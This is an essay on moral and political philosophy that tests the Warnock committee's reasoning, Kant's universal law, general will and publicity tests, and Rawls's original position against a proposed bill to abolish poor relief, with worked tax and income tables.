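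Agreement that there must be some limit does not show where to put it. The Spectator compared the committee's task to looking for the natural frontiers of a country that has none. The committee decided to allow research on embryos until 14 days after fertilisation, and it needed other reasons for choosing that day. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, proposed it because the first trace of the brain and spinal cord appears then and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The benefits of research mattered too. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined the submissions to the committee and concluded that the committee's approach was utilitarian. However, in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) describes the case for allowing research as partly utilitarian and the 14-day limit as intuitive, perhaps even sentimental.

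The popular question mattered more in the committee's discussion of surrogacy, where a woman carries a child for someone else. The committee separated whether a practice is wrong from whether the law should stop it. Most members thought surrogacy was wrong but did not want to make it a crime, because enforcing such a law would be intolerably intrusive. The committee unanimously found commercial agencies offensive, however, and recommended banning them. Warnock doubted that anyone could work out the harms and benefits of such agencies. She described the sentiment behind the ban as not wishing to live in "a society in which it is possible to trade in pregnancies".

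She admitted that this offers little to someone who disagrees. If women are willing and customers want to pay, she found it hard to reply except by saying that society does not want it. As evidence, she cited a questionnaire in the magazine *Woman*, whose readers were apparently more than 90 per cent against commercial surrogacy. She also accepted that opinion might change. Graham (2021), in *Infertility*, reports that her abhorrence of surrogacy soon proved not to be widely shared, and that she admitted she had been wrong to take such a firm view while chairing the discussion.

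Strong feeling extended beyond surrogacy. Warnock records that many people in Britain regarded the prospect of lesbian or gay couples bringing up children with "outrage and horror". Many of them would have said sincerely that they did not want to live in a society that allowed it. Yet such a couple's plan to raise a child would still work if everyone in their position did the same, and no end that every rational person must have would suffer. Asking whether people would want to live in such a society therefore gives a majority's distaste a weight that Kant's test does not.

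Kant's universal law formula would probably not condemn the surrogacy agencies either. If everyone who could make money by arranging pregnancies did so, the trade would flourish, and this does not seem to defeat any of the agents' own necessary ends. The committee's worry about exploitation falls under the humanity formula. Warnock fairly reports the reply from the committee's opponents that some women do not feel that surrogacy treats them as things, and that they should be free to do it.

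The theologian Higginson, in *What's Wrong with Warnock*, complained that the committee, though it summarised opposing views well, often chose between them simply by appealing to "the more generally held position". Chan (2015), in *A bioethics for all seasons*, defends the committee on the ground that its job was to find a workable policy among people who disagreed, not to produce watertight philosophy. Parliament did base a lasting law on its proposals in 1990. But in defending the committee this way, Chan concedes Higginson's point about its reasoning. Asking what society people want to live in helped the committee find a settlement, but a stable settlement isn't necessarily just.

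### Consequences and self-interest

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill complains that Kant shows only that the consequences of everyone acting immorally would be unwelcome. This objection is a greater threat to Kant's argument against indifference to others' needs than to his argument against false promises. A borrower's lie cannot work if everyone tells it, but Kant admits that a world where everyone is indifferent is possible. If the only thing wrong with that world is what would happen to the people in it, he seems to be judging by results.

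Kant needs facts about consequences. Beings who could never drown, starve or fall ill would have no reason to object to universal indifference, so the duty to help depends on human weakness. But he uses those facts to find out whether a person's will conflicts with itself, not to add up gains and losses. Evidence that indifference would make most people richer would not change his verdict, though it might change Mill's. Mill's objection that the test is really an appeal to consequences therefore fails against Kant, but it applies to the popular question of whether you would want to live in such a society. Someone who answers "I wouldn't want to live there, it would be miserable" is appealing only to consequences.

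Schopenhauer objected in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840) that Kant's argument for helping others is disguised selfishness. The man in Kant's example gives up indifference because he might need help himself. Schopenhauer compared him to a miser who hears a sermon on charity and feels like going out to beg, since both favour kindness because they expect to receive it. He concluded that a man confident enough of his own strength could happily will a world without kindness.

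A selfish man, however, would be foolish to follow Kant's advice to help others. Helping a stranger today does not make other strangers help him tomorrow, so he would do best to praise mutual aid and leave the helping to others. Kant never promises that help will be repaid. The man cannot will indifference as a law because he needs help himself, but his reason for helping is that he may not act on a maxim he cannot will as a law. He would have the same reason on a desert island with one dying companion who could never repay him.

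Suppose the confident man is rich and healthy, puts his chance of ever needing a stranger's help at one in a thousand, and would rather take that risk than spend a lifetime helping others. This may be a sensible bet, but Herman answers that the test is not a bet. She thinks the man depends on others because he is human, so good luck can make him less likely to need help but cannot free him from that dependence. I find this fully convincing only with Rawls's additions, because without them it is unclear why the man should ignore odds he knows.

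### People who accept the bad society

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must make the same judgement about every similar case, including one in which the roles are reversed. A Nazi who thinks that Jews should die must therefore accept that he should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Most people would then give up the judgement. But in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that a true fanatic could sincerely want to live in such a society, even as one of its victims, because he cares more about his ideal than about his own life.

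Hare's first reply was that such people are rare, and that many who think they are fanatics have not really imagined being the victim. He later went further in *Moral Thinking* (1981), arguing that someone who fully understands what the victims want must give their preferences the same weight as his own. The fanatic's ideal then has to outweigh everything that all his victims stand to lose, which it almost certainly cannot. By this stage Hare believed that "the requirement to universalize our prescriptions generates utilitarianism", as *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* quotes him. His answer to the fanatic therefore relies on a utilitarianism that Kant would have rejected.

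A Kantian could say instead that the fanatic has consented only for himself, and that his willingness to die gives him no authority to accept death on behalf of anyone else. This is more convincing than saying that he cannot rationally will his own destruction because it would end all his purposes. People do give their lives for causes, and not all of them are irrational.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit points out that Kant has the agent imagine everyone acting as she does, which is different from imagining that they do it to her. A white hotel owner in a segregated town who turns away black guests would still get a room wherever he went if every hotel owner did the same. He can therefore will his maxim as a law and affirm the resulting society. The golden rule, which Kant looked down on, does better here because it makes the owner imagine being turned away.

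Removing irrelevant details from the maxim, which helped with the borrower's cousin in Hull, doesn't help here either, because the guest's race is the owner's actual reason for refusing the room and so belongs in the maxim. Rawls would have the owner reason as if he did not know his own race. Parfit lets him keep that knowledge, but under his revised formula, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Black travellers have no good reason to will a principle that shuts them out, so the principle fails even if it suits the owner.

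The formula also drops maxims. Parfit thought maxims made Kant's test unreliable, since a person who keeps a promise for purely selfish reasons may have a bad maxim but still does the right thing. Dropping them is an advantage when judging policy, because nobody has to work out what the maxim of a law would be.

Parfit thinks that people have reasons to care about how things go for everyone, as well as reasons to care about themselves, and that it is often rational to act on either. On this view, the hotel owner could rationally will equal treatment even though he would lose something by it, so giving everyone a say need not rule out every principle. The travellers have both kinds of reason to reject segregation.

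Parfit builds a larger argument on this, starting from the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose these principles, and he argues that no one's other reasons are strong enough to make the choice irrational. Any other principles would make things go worse, and the people burdened by them would lack sufficient reason to will them. So the only principles everyone could rationally will are the ones a rule consequentialist would choose. Parfit concluded that Kantians and consequentialists were converging, and compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain.

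The weak point is the claim about other reasons. If the best principles would require a few people to die or live in misery, it is not obvious that those few could rationally will them. Parfit believed they could, because a person may rationally give up his life to save several strangers. Someone who denies this can accept the revised formula and reject the route to consequentialism. Whether or not it leads to consequentialism, the formula needs a prior view about what people have reason to want, whereas Kant hoped to derive morality from the structure of willing alone. It is therefore a new theory, though it deals with the segregated hotel better than Kant's version does.

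### The bill to end poor relief

A voter who supports the repeal bill because she never wants to help anyone fails this step, since she may become destitute and cannot rationally will that nobody help her. The argument also counts against the repeal, which would leave people without food or shelter dependent on finding a willing donor. But a voter who gives generously and wants others to do so freely has not willed a world without help. Kant's argument shows that each person has a duty to help sometimes, but not yet that the state may tax people to fund that help.

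## Could a whole people agree? Kant's own test for laws

A tax to fund poor relief is a law, so Kant would have legislators judge it by the general will test. A law passes if a whole people could agree to it. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant adds that everyone then has a duty to regard the law as just, even if the people would probably reject it today.

### A contract that nobody signed

Kant calls the agreement behind this test the original contract, and he denies that it ever took place. If the authority of law depended on a real contract, he argues, people would owe no obedience to any constitution until they found a document or a reliable tradition recording it. He mentions the French revolutionary Danton, who supposedly reasoned that since nobody had made the contract, all existing property and rights were void. For Kant the contract is an idea of reason, a standard drawn from reasoning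 rather than history. A ruler can measure a law against it whether or not anyone ever made such a contract.

Kant uses agreement as the standard because a person who decides for others may wrong them, but cannot wrong himself by what he decides for himself. A law that all decide for all would therefore wrong nobody. Horn (2025), in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*, traces this to Rousseau's idea of a general will. He points out that Kant usually has a monarch carry out the test alone by imagining what a people of mature understanding would prescribe for itself.

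Kant thinks no law can rest on happiness, because people disagree about it and change their minds about it. The monarch is therefore not supposed to make laws by imagining what would make the people happy. Kant calls a government that treats its subjects as children, and makes them happy in its own way, "the greatest conceivable despotism". The legislator should let each person pursue happiness as they see fit, as long as this leaves everyone else the same freedom.

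This is the universal principle of right applied to a law instead of a single action. It rests on what Kant considers the only right people have from birth, which is to be independent of other people's constraining choices, as far as everyone can be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle covers only conduct that affects others, and it concerns what people choose, not what they merely wish for. The restriction to choices makes poor relief harder to justify, because Kant treats a person's mere need as irrelevant to right.

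### Nobles, estates and a war

Kant's first example of a law that fails the test is one making some subjects a hereditary ruling class. Being born is not something a person does, he argues, so it cannot give anyone a higher legal standing. A nobleman may leave his son his land, but not his rank. Every subject must be able to reach any position they can attain through talent, hard work and luck.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be irrational for people outside the class to accept fewer privileges than those inside it, and no information could bring everyone to agree. This conclusion seems hasty. If reliable evidence showed that the sons of old families governed so well that farmers would be twice as rich under them, some farmers would have a good reason to agree. Kant would still reject the law, because it would permanently shut out an able farmer's son. Agreement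 is impossible because Kant gives every subject equal legal standing, regardless of what each could expect to gain.

The war tax works differently because the facts matter there. Suppose the owners of four equal estates must raise 400 for a war. If each pays 100, the tax passes Kant's test, even if all four think the war is a blunder. The war may be unavoidable for reasons they do not know, and if it is, they could all agree to pay. If two owners pay 200 each and the others pay nothing, the tax fails, because those two could not agree to cover the others' share when the estates are equal. Proof that the war was necessary would not change this, since it would give no reason for only these two to pay.

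It might help justify the exemption if the two exempt owners were already housing soldiers at a cost of 200 each, since all four owners would then carry the same burden. The legislator has to know what counts as a burden before he can compare them.

He also needs to decide what a proportionate share is. Suppose the estates have yearly incomes of 600, 200, 100 and 100, and the government still needs 400.

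| Tax rule | Owner with 600 pays | Owner with 200 pays | Each owner with 100 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sum from everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% of income | 240 | 80 | 40 |
| Two thirds of income above 100 | 333 | 67 | 0 |

Charging everyone the same sum would take the entire income of the two smallest estates, and it is hard to see how their owners could agree to that. The second rule fits Kant's word "proportionately" best. Under the third, two owners pay nothing, as in the levy he condemned. But this rule would exempt anyone whose income fell to 100, so it is not favouritism, and a whole people could possibly agree to it. A legislator cannot use the general will test to choose between the second and third rules. Kant did not expect the test to settle such choices, since he held that a legislator who applies it correctly may still misjudge what is prudent.

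A law can be unjust even if the whole people agrees to it today. Kant's example is a law that declares certain religious doctrines permanent. He argues that a people could not bind itself in this way because it would stop its descendants from correcting its mistakes. Actual agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a just law.

### Policies that only work in secret

Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant added a test that people outside the government can use to judge its policies. Under this test, any action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim "is not compatible with publicity". If a person has to hide a maxim because announcing it would make everyone oppose him and defeat his purpose, Kant thinks they would oppose him only because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

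One of his examples is a large state whose territory is split by a small one. The large state wants to annex its neighbour to join the two halves. If it announced beforehand that it takes over small states whenever they are in the way, the small states would form an alliance, or rival powers would compete for the territory. The plan can work only if it is kept secret, so it is unjust.

The reasoning resembles the argument against the false promise, where the borrower's plan fails if everyone acts on it. Here the large state's plan fails if everyone knows of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity calls this a test of hypothetical publicity, because nobody has to publish anything. A tax office can therefore keep its inspection dates secret, since its inspections will still work if it announces that it inspects firms without warning.

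Kant warns that the publicity test can show that a policy is unjust but not that it is just, because a state with overwhelming power has no need to hide its maxims. Horn adds that under a reign of terror an unjust law might meet no protest because nobody would dare. The test thus detects wrongdoing by the weak more reliably than wrongdoing by the powerful, which weakens Kant's own use of it against rebellion. He argues that rebels must keep their plans secret, whereas a ruler can openly threaten to execute them. But the ruler can do so because he has irresistible power, which by Kant's own account does not show that he is acting justly.

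Kant also offers a positive version of the publicity test: maxims that need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. He explains it only briefly and postpones the rest. A dictator's threat to shoot strikers would seem to pass this test, since it deters only those who hear it. Kant could reply that he means maxims that succeed by removing the public's distrust, but then a critic must first find out whether the public trusts the policy or merely fears it.

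Modern writers mostly know the publicity principle through Rawls, who, as Hooker (2010) notes in *Publicity in morality*, traced it back through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant. In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein take the principle from Rawls to limit how governments steer people's choices. They would forbid a government to select any policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. One of their reasons is practical, since a government that adopts such a policy faces embarrassment or worse if the policy comes out, and they mention the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A pension scheme that enrols workers unless they opt out would pass easily, because the employer can explain the scheme and most workers may still stay in.

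Their rule is easier to apply than Kant's, because it requires only a judgement about what officials could say in public. But it has the same weakness, since a government with a prejudiced electorate may willingly defend a cruel policy.

Scholars also invoke Kant to support openness between states. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, examines this use at a time when many see transparency as a way to make global institutions more democratic. Kant's test gives only limited support to open meetings, because negotiators could bargain behind closed doors and still pass it, provided they could openly admit the principles on which they bargained.

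### How the tests relate to the categorical imperative

In both tests, someone imagines a rule that holds for everyone, or that everyone knows, and looks for a conflict. Guyer disagrees with Wood and Willaschek about whether Kant derived the tests from the categorical imperative.

Guyer argues, partly by elimination, that the duty to live under law must be moral. Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reasoning, prudence and morality. Prudence aims at happiness, and Kant denies that the state's purpose is to make people happy. Right, the enforceable part of morality, covers less than justice in the everyday sense. Guyer mentions Kant's case of a servant whose agreed wage has lost much of its value to inflation. Fairness may call for paying him more, but he has no enforceable claim to it.

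The best-known recent case for independence is Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009). Ripstein starts from each person's right to be their own master and argues that people can enjoy this right together only under public institutions. *Law and Morality in Kant* (Brecher and Hirsch 2026) explains that his argument does not rely on the categorical imperative or on Kant's theory of the autonomous will. This makes it attractive to philosophers who want Kant's politics without his metaphysics of freedom.

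Some of Kant's statements favour independence. He writes that reason does not demand that I limit my own freedom for the sake of the law of right, but establishes only that my freedom has limits and that other people may enforce them. This seems quite different from a command about my own maxims.

Supporters of derivation reply that Kant calls the autonomy of the will the sole principle of all moral laws, and that he describes the law of right as imposing an obligation. If that obligation did not come from autonomy, it would be a large exception for Kant to leave unexplained. Guyer's argument is strong evidence that Kant placed right within morality, but weaker evidence that he showed how to derive right from morality. A person could accept Guyer's view of what Kant believed and still doubt that the derivation works.

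Horn defends a position between the two. He thinks the general will test is a weakened form of the categorical imperative, and that Kant designed this test for states as they are. Both are formal procedures for finding rules that everyone concerned could share, but they differ in several ways.

| | Categorical imperative | General will test |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A person's maxim | A proposed law |
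| Who carries it out | Any person deciding how to act | The legislator, in practice often a monarch |
| Who must be able to share the rule | All rational beings | The members of one people |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, outward obedience is enough |
| What passing means | The maxim is permissible at any time and place | The law is valid for that people, though it may need improving |

Horn would even change the standard English translation of the principle of right. The German word *allgemein* can mean "universal" or "general", and he thinks the principle concerns general laws, which hold for a particular people at a particular time.

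Horn argues against the view that Kant derived law straight from the categorical imperative. Kant's book on religion describes a community living directly under moral laws, which Kant identifies with an invisible church, not a state. Horn argues that Kant would have described the state in those terms if he had derived law that way. Horn also argues against the view that law is independent of morality, because nobody can compel the monarch to carry out the test honestly, so only the monarch's own morality binds him to it.

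The argument from religion does not seem to refute Guyer. He can agree that a state must not try to enforce virtue, since on his view right is only the enforceable part of morality. Horn's comparison is still useful because it explains how a law can pass the test in one country and fail in another. For example, a duty to help maintain a sea wall might pass among people who live below sea level but be pointless in the mountains.

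Rivera (2000), in *Moral Principles and Agreement*, warns against the opposite mistake of reading the universal law formula itself as a question about what everyone could agree to. She thinks Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas read it this way. She argues that agreement suits law because legal duties are always owed to others. Two people who make a contract form a common will, and each may then hold the other to it. But Kant's ethics also includes duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, and these do not depend on anyone else's agreement. If Rivera is right, critics of a law should not assume that it fails the categorical imperative merely because some people could not agree to it.

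The dispute also affects what a critic can do when the general will test gives no answer. If right derives from the categorical imperative, she may be able to fall back on the humanity formula. Otherwise, she must base her objection on the idea of people's freedom from one another.

### Whether "possibly" lets too much through

A people could possibly agree to many bad laws. Horn thinks Kant requires little more of a law than that it leave people free to act, coordinate their actions by a general rule, be enforceable, and have the form of law. He argues that a rule giving men substantial privileges over women would meet all of these requirements, as would one giving full citizenship only to the economically independent. Kant accepted unequal rights of both kinds.

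But Horn's list omits Kant's best argument, the one against a hereditary nobility. Kant argues that nobody can inherit a higher legal rank, because birth is not an act. By the same reasoning, nobody can acquire one by being born male, so Kant failed to apply his argument consistently. Horn is right that the word "possibly" excludes very little by itself. Kant's test excludes unjust laws because it assumes that the parties have equal standing, and a legislator who misunderstands that standing will get the wrong answer while believing that he has followed the procedure.

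Horn also complains that the test guarantees no particular rights. Kant has no list of goods that people need to act freely, such as health, education and access to information. Horn argues that Kant therefore cannot explain why censorship is worse than a ban on Sunday shopping, and that nothing prevents a monarch from restricting human rights in a formally correct way.

Kant argues against censorship by calling freedom of the pen, the right to criticise the government in print, the only safeguard of the people's rights. A ruler who suppresses criticism also deprives himself of the knowledge he needs to correct his mistakes. Closing the shops on Sunday neither removes that safeguard nor keeps the ruler ignorant. Kant also holds that people cannot give up all their rights by contract, because someone with no rights could not be a party to a contract. This rules out even voluntary slavery.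 His arguments give much less support to a claimed right to schooling or medical care.

Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, accept that Kant's constitution is mostly procedural but do not treat this as a defect. On their reading, the right to freedom affects matters such as who bears the burden of proof in court. It allows judges to review the content of legislation only in rare cases of egregious injustice. They observe that this is closer to how British courts work than to the strong judicial review that many modern Kantians favour. A country that wants a fuller list of rights can still enact one, since a whole people could agree to it, but critics could not use the general will test to show that a country must enact one.

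### What subjects may do about an unjust law

A law that taxes two estates and spares their neighbours plainly fails the test. Kant says the owners may protest but must still pay. He holds that even a ruler who has violated the original contract and governs as a tyrant keeps his right to obedience, and he calls rebellion the greatest crime in a commonwealth.

Kant argues that if the people could judge the ruler, someone would have to decide between them whenever they disagreed. That judge would be the real head of state, and the same problem would arise. He adds that a constitution could not contain a right to overthrow itself. Kant thought the British leaders of 1688 had understood this, because they pretended that James II had abdicated when they had forced him out.

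Kant sets one limit on obedience. In a passage that Horn quotes from Kant's book on religion, he writes that people must not obey a command to do something bad in itself. An official may therefore refuse to sign a false confession, but he may not join an armed uprising against the government that ordered it.

Kant's argument works well against writing a right of rebellion into a constitution. It does not prove that rebelling against a tyrant is always morally wrong, because the lack of an agreed judge is a problem for the tyrant's claims too. It also leaves out the possibility that power can be divided. A constitutional court can strike down a statute without governing the country, and a legislature can sometimes amend the constitution in response, so no single body needs the last word on everything. Without such procedures, the ruler judges whether his own laws pass the general will and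 publicity tests. Horn thinks these tests would make full sense only as legally regulated procedures of this sort.

### Whether imaginary consent can bind anyone

A builder who replaces my roof while I am on holiday cannot bill me just because I would have agreed to the work. Likewise, it seems that a government cannot bind me to its laws just because I could have agreed to them, especially if I voted against them.

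This is not a serious objection to Kant, because he does not think that consent creates the duty to obey. He holds that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must live under common laws whether they want to or not, and that others may force them to do so. Without public law, each person would act on their own judgement of what was right, and everyone else would be subject to that judgement. Possible agreement only limits which laws the ruler may make. The builder needs my actual consent because he has no prior right to mend my roof, whereas Kant's legislator already has authority and needs a standard for using it.

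The reply succeeds but makes agreement less important than the name of the test suggests. If nobody's consent is the source of the obligation, the test depends mainly on the reasons why a free and equal person could or could not accept a law. A person who rejects Kant's account of freedom and equality will not be persuaded by hearing that she could have agreed.

Kant may later have wanted more than imaginary agreement. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that in a true republic the citizens act through their delegates. Kleingeld thinks Kant had changed his mind, since he no longer speaks there of laws to which citizens could have consented. Davies (2020), in *Kant on Welfare*, doubts this. A year after the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant again wrote that a constitution may be republican merely in how the sovereign governs, provided he governs by analogy with laws that a people would give itself.

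### Taxing the wealthy to support the poor

In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant argues that the state may tax the wealthy to support the poor. In his account, the people have united into a society that is to maintain itself perpetually, and they have submitted to the state's authority so that it will maintain members who cannot provide for "even their most necessary natural needs". The wealthy owe their existence to the state's protection and care, and this debt gives the state a right to their contribution.

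Davies knows of no other explicit support for welfare in Kant's political writings, and he thinks the passage fits badly with the rest of them. Kant taught that duties of right are duties not to do things, and that the state exists to protect property, which a tax for the poor appears to take away.

Davies rejects the simplest account of taxation, that the state collects what everyone already has a moral duty to give. He argues that a tax cannot make anyone adopt the maxim of helping others, and that because the duty to help is loose, people can also fulfil it by lending things or giving their time. He adds that if the state could enforce every loose duty, it could order people to go to the gym.

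On the most minimal reading, the government feeds hungry people "for the sake of the state", as Kant puts it, because they may otherwise riot. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant permits some restrictions on imports for a similar reason, because a state needs prosperity to resist its enemies. On this reading, the government would owe nothing to poor people who were too few or too weak to cause trouble. Mikalsen (2025), in *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, objects that Kant lists poor relief among the effects that follow from the nature of the civil union, which suggests that relief does not depend on the danger of unrest.

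Mikalsen defends what he calls the republican view, which he finds in Ripstein, Ernest Weinrib and Helga Varden. On this view the state must relieve poverty because it enforces private property. Ripstein imagines a country where private owners hold every piece of land. A person who owns none would do wrong merely by standing anywhere without permission. Ripstein thinks the destitute are in the same position, because they can stay alive only if somebody chooses to help them. He thinks this dependence is incompatible with being one's own master.

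Davies replies that the landless person needs permission to use her own body, whereas the destitute person may use her body and whatever else she has, and so lacks resources, not permission. Mikalsen answers that the cases do not have to match in every respect, since in both of them property law leaves someone unable to remain independent. Mikalsen's argument seems stronger. A penniless woman outside a bakery is strong enough to pick up a loaf, but a law that the state enforces stops her. Everyone lacks permission to take some things they do not own, but she lacks permission to take any food at all.

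Guyer's argument for relief, as Davies presents it, comes closest to the general will test. Before there was property, anyone could look for food on any land, so nobody could rationally consent to a system of property that left them less able to support themselves than they were before. Davies objects that Kant lets people acquire property, at least provisionally, before there is a state, so they may not need everyone's consent. He adds that having a child also limits where other people may stand, yet nobody thinks parents need everyone's permission. These objections fairly challenge Guyer's account of how property begins. They have less force when his argument is used to judge a statute, because a whole people must still be able to agree to the law that enforces property, however the owners first acquired it.

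Other readers want much more than a safety net. Sarah Holtman argues that the state should ensure things such as education and housing, so that everyone can take part in making the laws. Rafeeq Hasan wants it to reduce the power that institutions give some people over others, possibly through a universal basic income. Mikalsen thinks the state should limit great fortunes, because the rich can use money to gain more influence over legislation. These proposals may well be compatible with Kant's principles, but his text supports them less than it supports a safety net. He says that the equality of subjects is consistent with the greatest inequality in their possessions, and his passage on taxation mentions only basic needs.

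The American Institute for Economic Research, a think tank, reads Kant as forbidding poor relief beyond basic necessities. It quotes his warning that poverty must not become "a means of acquisition for the lazy". In Kant's text, however, the warning is part of an argument for funding relief from current taxes instead of accumulated endowments, so it is weak evidence for a cap on how much the poor may receive.

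### The bill to end poor relief

The repeal probably fails the general will test. Property law would still forbid the destitute to take food or sleep on other people's land, and a person with nothing could not agree to a law that left her survival to the owners' choice. She would depend on donors' goodwill even if private charity were generous enough, as supporters might argue it could be. Someone who regards relief only as a precaution against unrest would allow the repeal unless it endangered the state.

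## Choosing principles without knowing one's own place: Rawls's original position

Someone who asks whether a whole people could agree to a law may imagine them agreeing for reasons that suit him. In an example from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) says that a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Rawls therefore imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing whether they are rich or poor. He calls this choice the original position, and he calls the condition that hides each person's place the veil of ignorance.

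Rawls saw himself as continuing the contract theories of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and he agreed with Kant that the contract never took place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* uses Locke to explain why the veil of ignorance matters. The people in Locke's account know their sex and wealth when they agree to set up a government. Women and poor men might rationally accept one in which only propertied men vote, because they would gain more from order than they would lose by giving up the vote. Everyone consents, but the terms are unfair because the powerful can hold out for a better deal.

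### What the choosers know

Rawls calls the choosers the parties. Each tries to get the best terms for himself and takes no interest in how the others fare. This doesn't make the parties selfish, since they may care deeply about their children or their church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to trustees, who must look after their own beneficiary and may not give her money to another trustee's beneficiary. The parties also feel no envy, so none would accept a loss just to see others have less.

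The veil hides a person's class, talents, sex, race, values and attitude to risk. It also hides how rich the society is and which generation the parties belong to, so they can't agree to use up resources at their descendants' expense. Critics such as O'Neill and Charles Mills think this procedure leaves out the wrong things. The parties know general facts about economics and psychology, although G. A. Cohen objects to basing fundamental principles on facts.

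The parties don't know what they want from life, so they need some other basis for choosing principles. Rawls's answer is a list of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's plans turn out to be. They include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The parties assume that they want more of these goods rather than less. Some may turn out to have no use for money, as a monk might, but nobody has to accept a larger share than they want.

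Behind the veil, a self-interested person has to consider how a principle would affect everyone, because they might turn out to be anyone. Rawls therefore doesn't need to make the parties kind to get a fair result. Making them kind would seem simpler, but he would have to decide how kind, and parties who cared half as much about strangers as about themselves might choose different principles from parties who cared a fifth as much.

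The veil also rules out bargaining. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains that the outcome of a bargain depends on what each side brings to it, such as money or negotiating skill, and that almost any outcome is possible if the starting points are unequal enough. Behind the veil, everyone has the same information and the same reasons, so Rawls can let one person chosen at random decide for all. Some critics object that this is not a contract, since nobody gives anything in exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, some agreements are mutual pledges, as in a marriage, and each party in the original position promises to live by the principles on condition that the others do too.

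The parties choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, its economic system and the family. People are born into these institutions, which shape what they come to want as well as what they get. The parties therefore compare social positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, rather than named individuals. Rawls warns that intuitions about dividing things among people we know may be a poor guide to designing a society. A legislature later applies the chosen principles when it makes ordinary laws.

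### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can have together. These include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. Rawls does not count the right to own factories or unlimited freedom of contract among them.

The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance of reaching and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls calls the latter condition the difference principle. The first principle takes priority over the second, so a government may not take away some people's votes in return for higher incomes, even if those people would welcome the exchange.

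The difference principle allows unequal incomes. Suppose strict equality would leave everyone with £12,000 a year, because nobody would earn more by training for difficult work or starting a business. If higher pay for some people raised the lowest income to £14,000, the principle would require the inequality. Rawls's earlier wording required only that inequalities be to everyone's advantage, which many different systems could satisfy. The final wording requires the system that does most for the people at the bottom.

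Supporters of the bill to abolish poor relief say that the money belongs to those who earned it. Rawls replies that nobody deserves to be born talented or into a rich family. He treats the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset, from which the talented may gain only on terms that also help the less fortunate. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the original position is biased against the earners, because it can produce only principles about how shares should look, not about how people came by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls answered that his principle requires no particular pattern of incomes and that whatever results from a fair social process is just. This answers only part of the objection, because the parties choose the rules of that process by looking at the social positions it creates.

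### Three ways to divide incomes

Suppose a society has five classes of equal size and can choose between three systems of tax and relief. The table gives yearly incomes after tax, in thousands of pounds.

| System | Incomes, from poorest class to richest | Average | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 2, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 30.4 | 2 | 14.87 |
| A guaranteed floor | 10, 19, 27, 35, 50 | 28.2 | 10 | 16.01 |
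| Worst-off put first | 14, 18, 22, 26, 32 | 22.4 | 14 | 15.34 |

Abolishing relief gives the highest average, and putting the worst-off first gives the highest minimum. The floor gives the highest sum of the logarithms of incomes, a measure that counts every doubling of an income equally, whether from 2 to 4 or from 30 to 60.

The economist John Harsanyi described something like the veil in 1953, and Rawls credits him with the closest earlier version he knew of. Harsanyi argued that a person with no idea which position she will occupy should assume an equal chance of each. She should choose the system that gives her the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for her. With equal chances, this is the system with the highest average utility.

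Harsanyi's rule maximises average utility rather than average income, so it does not necessarily favour abolishing relief. In this example it would if every extra pound were worth the same to rich and poor. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, however, the drop from 10 to 2 in the lowest class outweighs the gains of all the others, and Harsanyi's chooser picks the floor. She would have to give losses at the bottom much more weight than that to put the worst-off first. If she scored each income x as −1/x, the floor would still win narrowly, with a total of −0.238 against −0.242. If she used −1/x², the third system would win.

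Rawls denies that the parties should assume equal chances. He has them use the maximin rule, choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi called this irrational, and it often is. A person using maximin would turn down a gamble that pays either nothing or £1,000 for one that pays either a tenth of a penny or £1. Rawls accepts that maximin is usually a bad rule. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is rational when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure, and the other options could leave her in a position she could not accept.

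The choice in the original position is also permanent. Someone who loses a bet can usually earn the money back, but a person who has agreed to the basic rules of her society cannot choose again once she discovers her place in it. Rawls thinks even people who enjoy gambling should be careful, since they could end up in a society that gives them no chance to gamble. His argument is most convincing about liberty of conscience, because a person who would risk her right to practise her religion for a chance at a higher income does not seem to take her religion seriously.

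The maximin argument counts heavily against abolishing relief, assuming that nobody can live decently on £2,000 a year. It gives much weaker support for choosing the third system over the floor. If £10,000 is enough for a modest but decent life, the floor has no intolerable outcome, so the last of the three conditions fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that maximin is not rational when every option guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate minimum. Rawls therefore needs other reasons for insisting on the difference principle.

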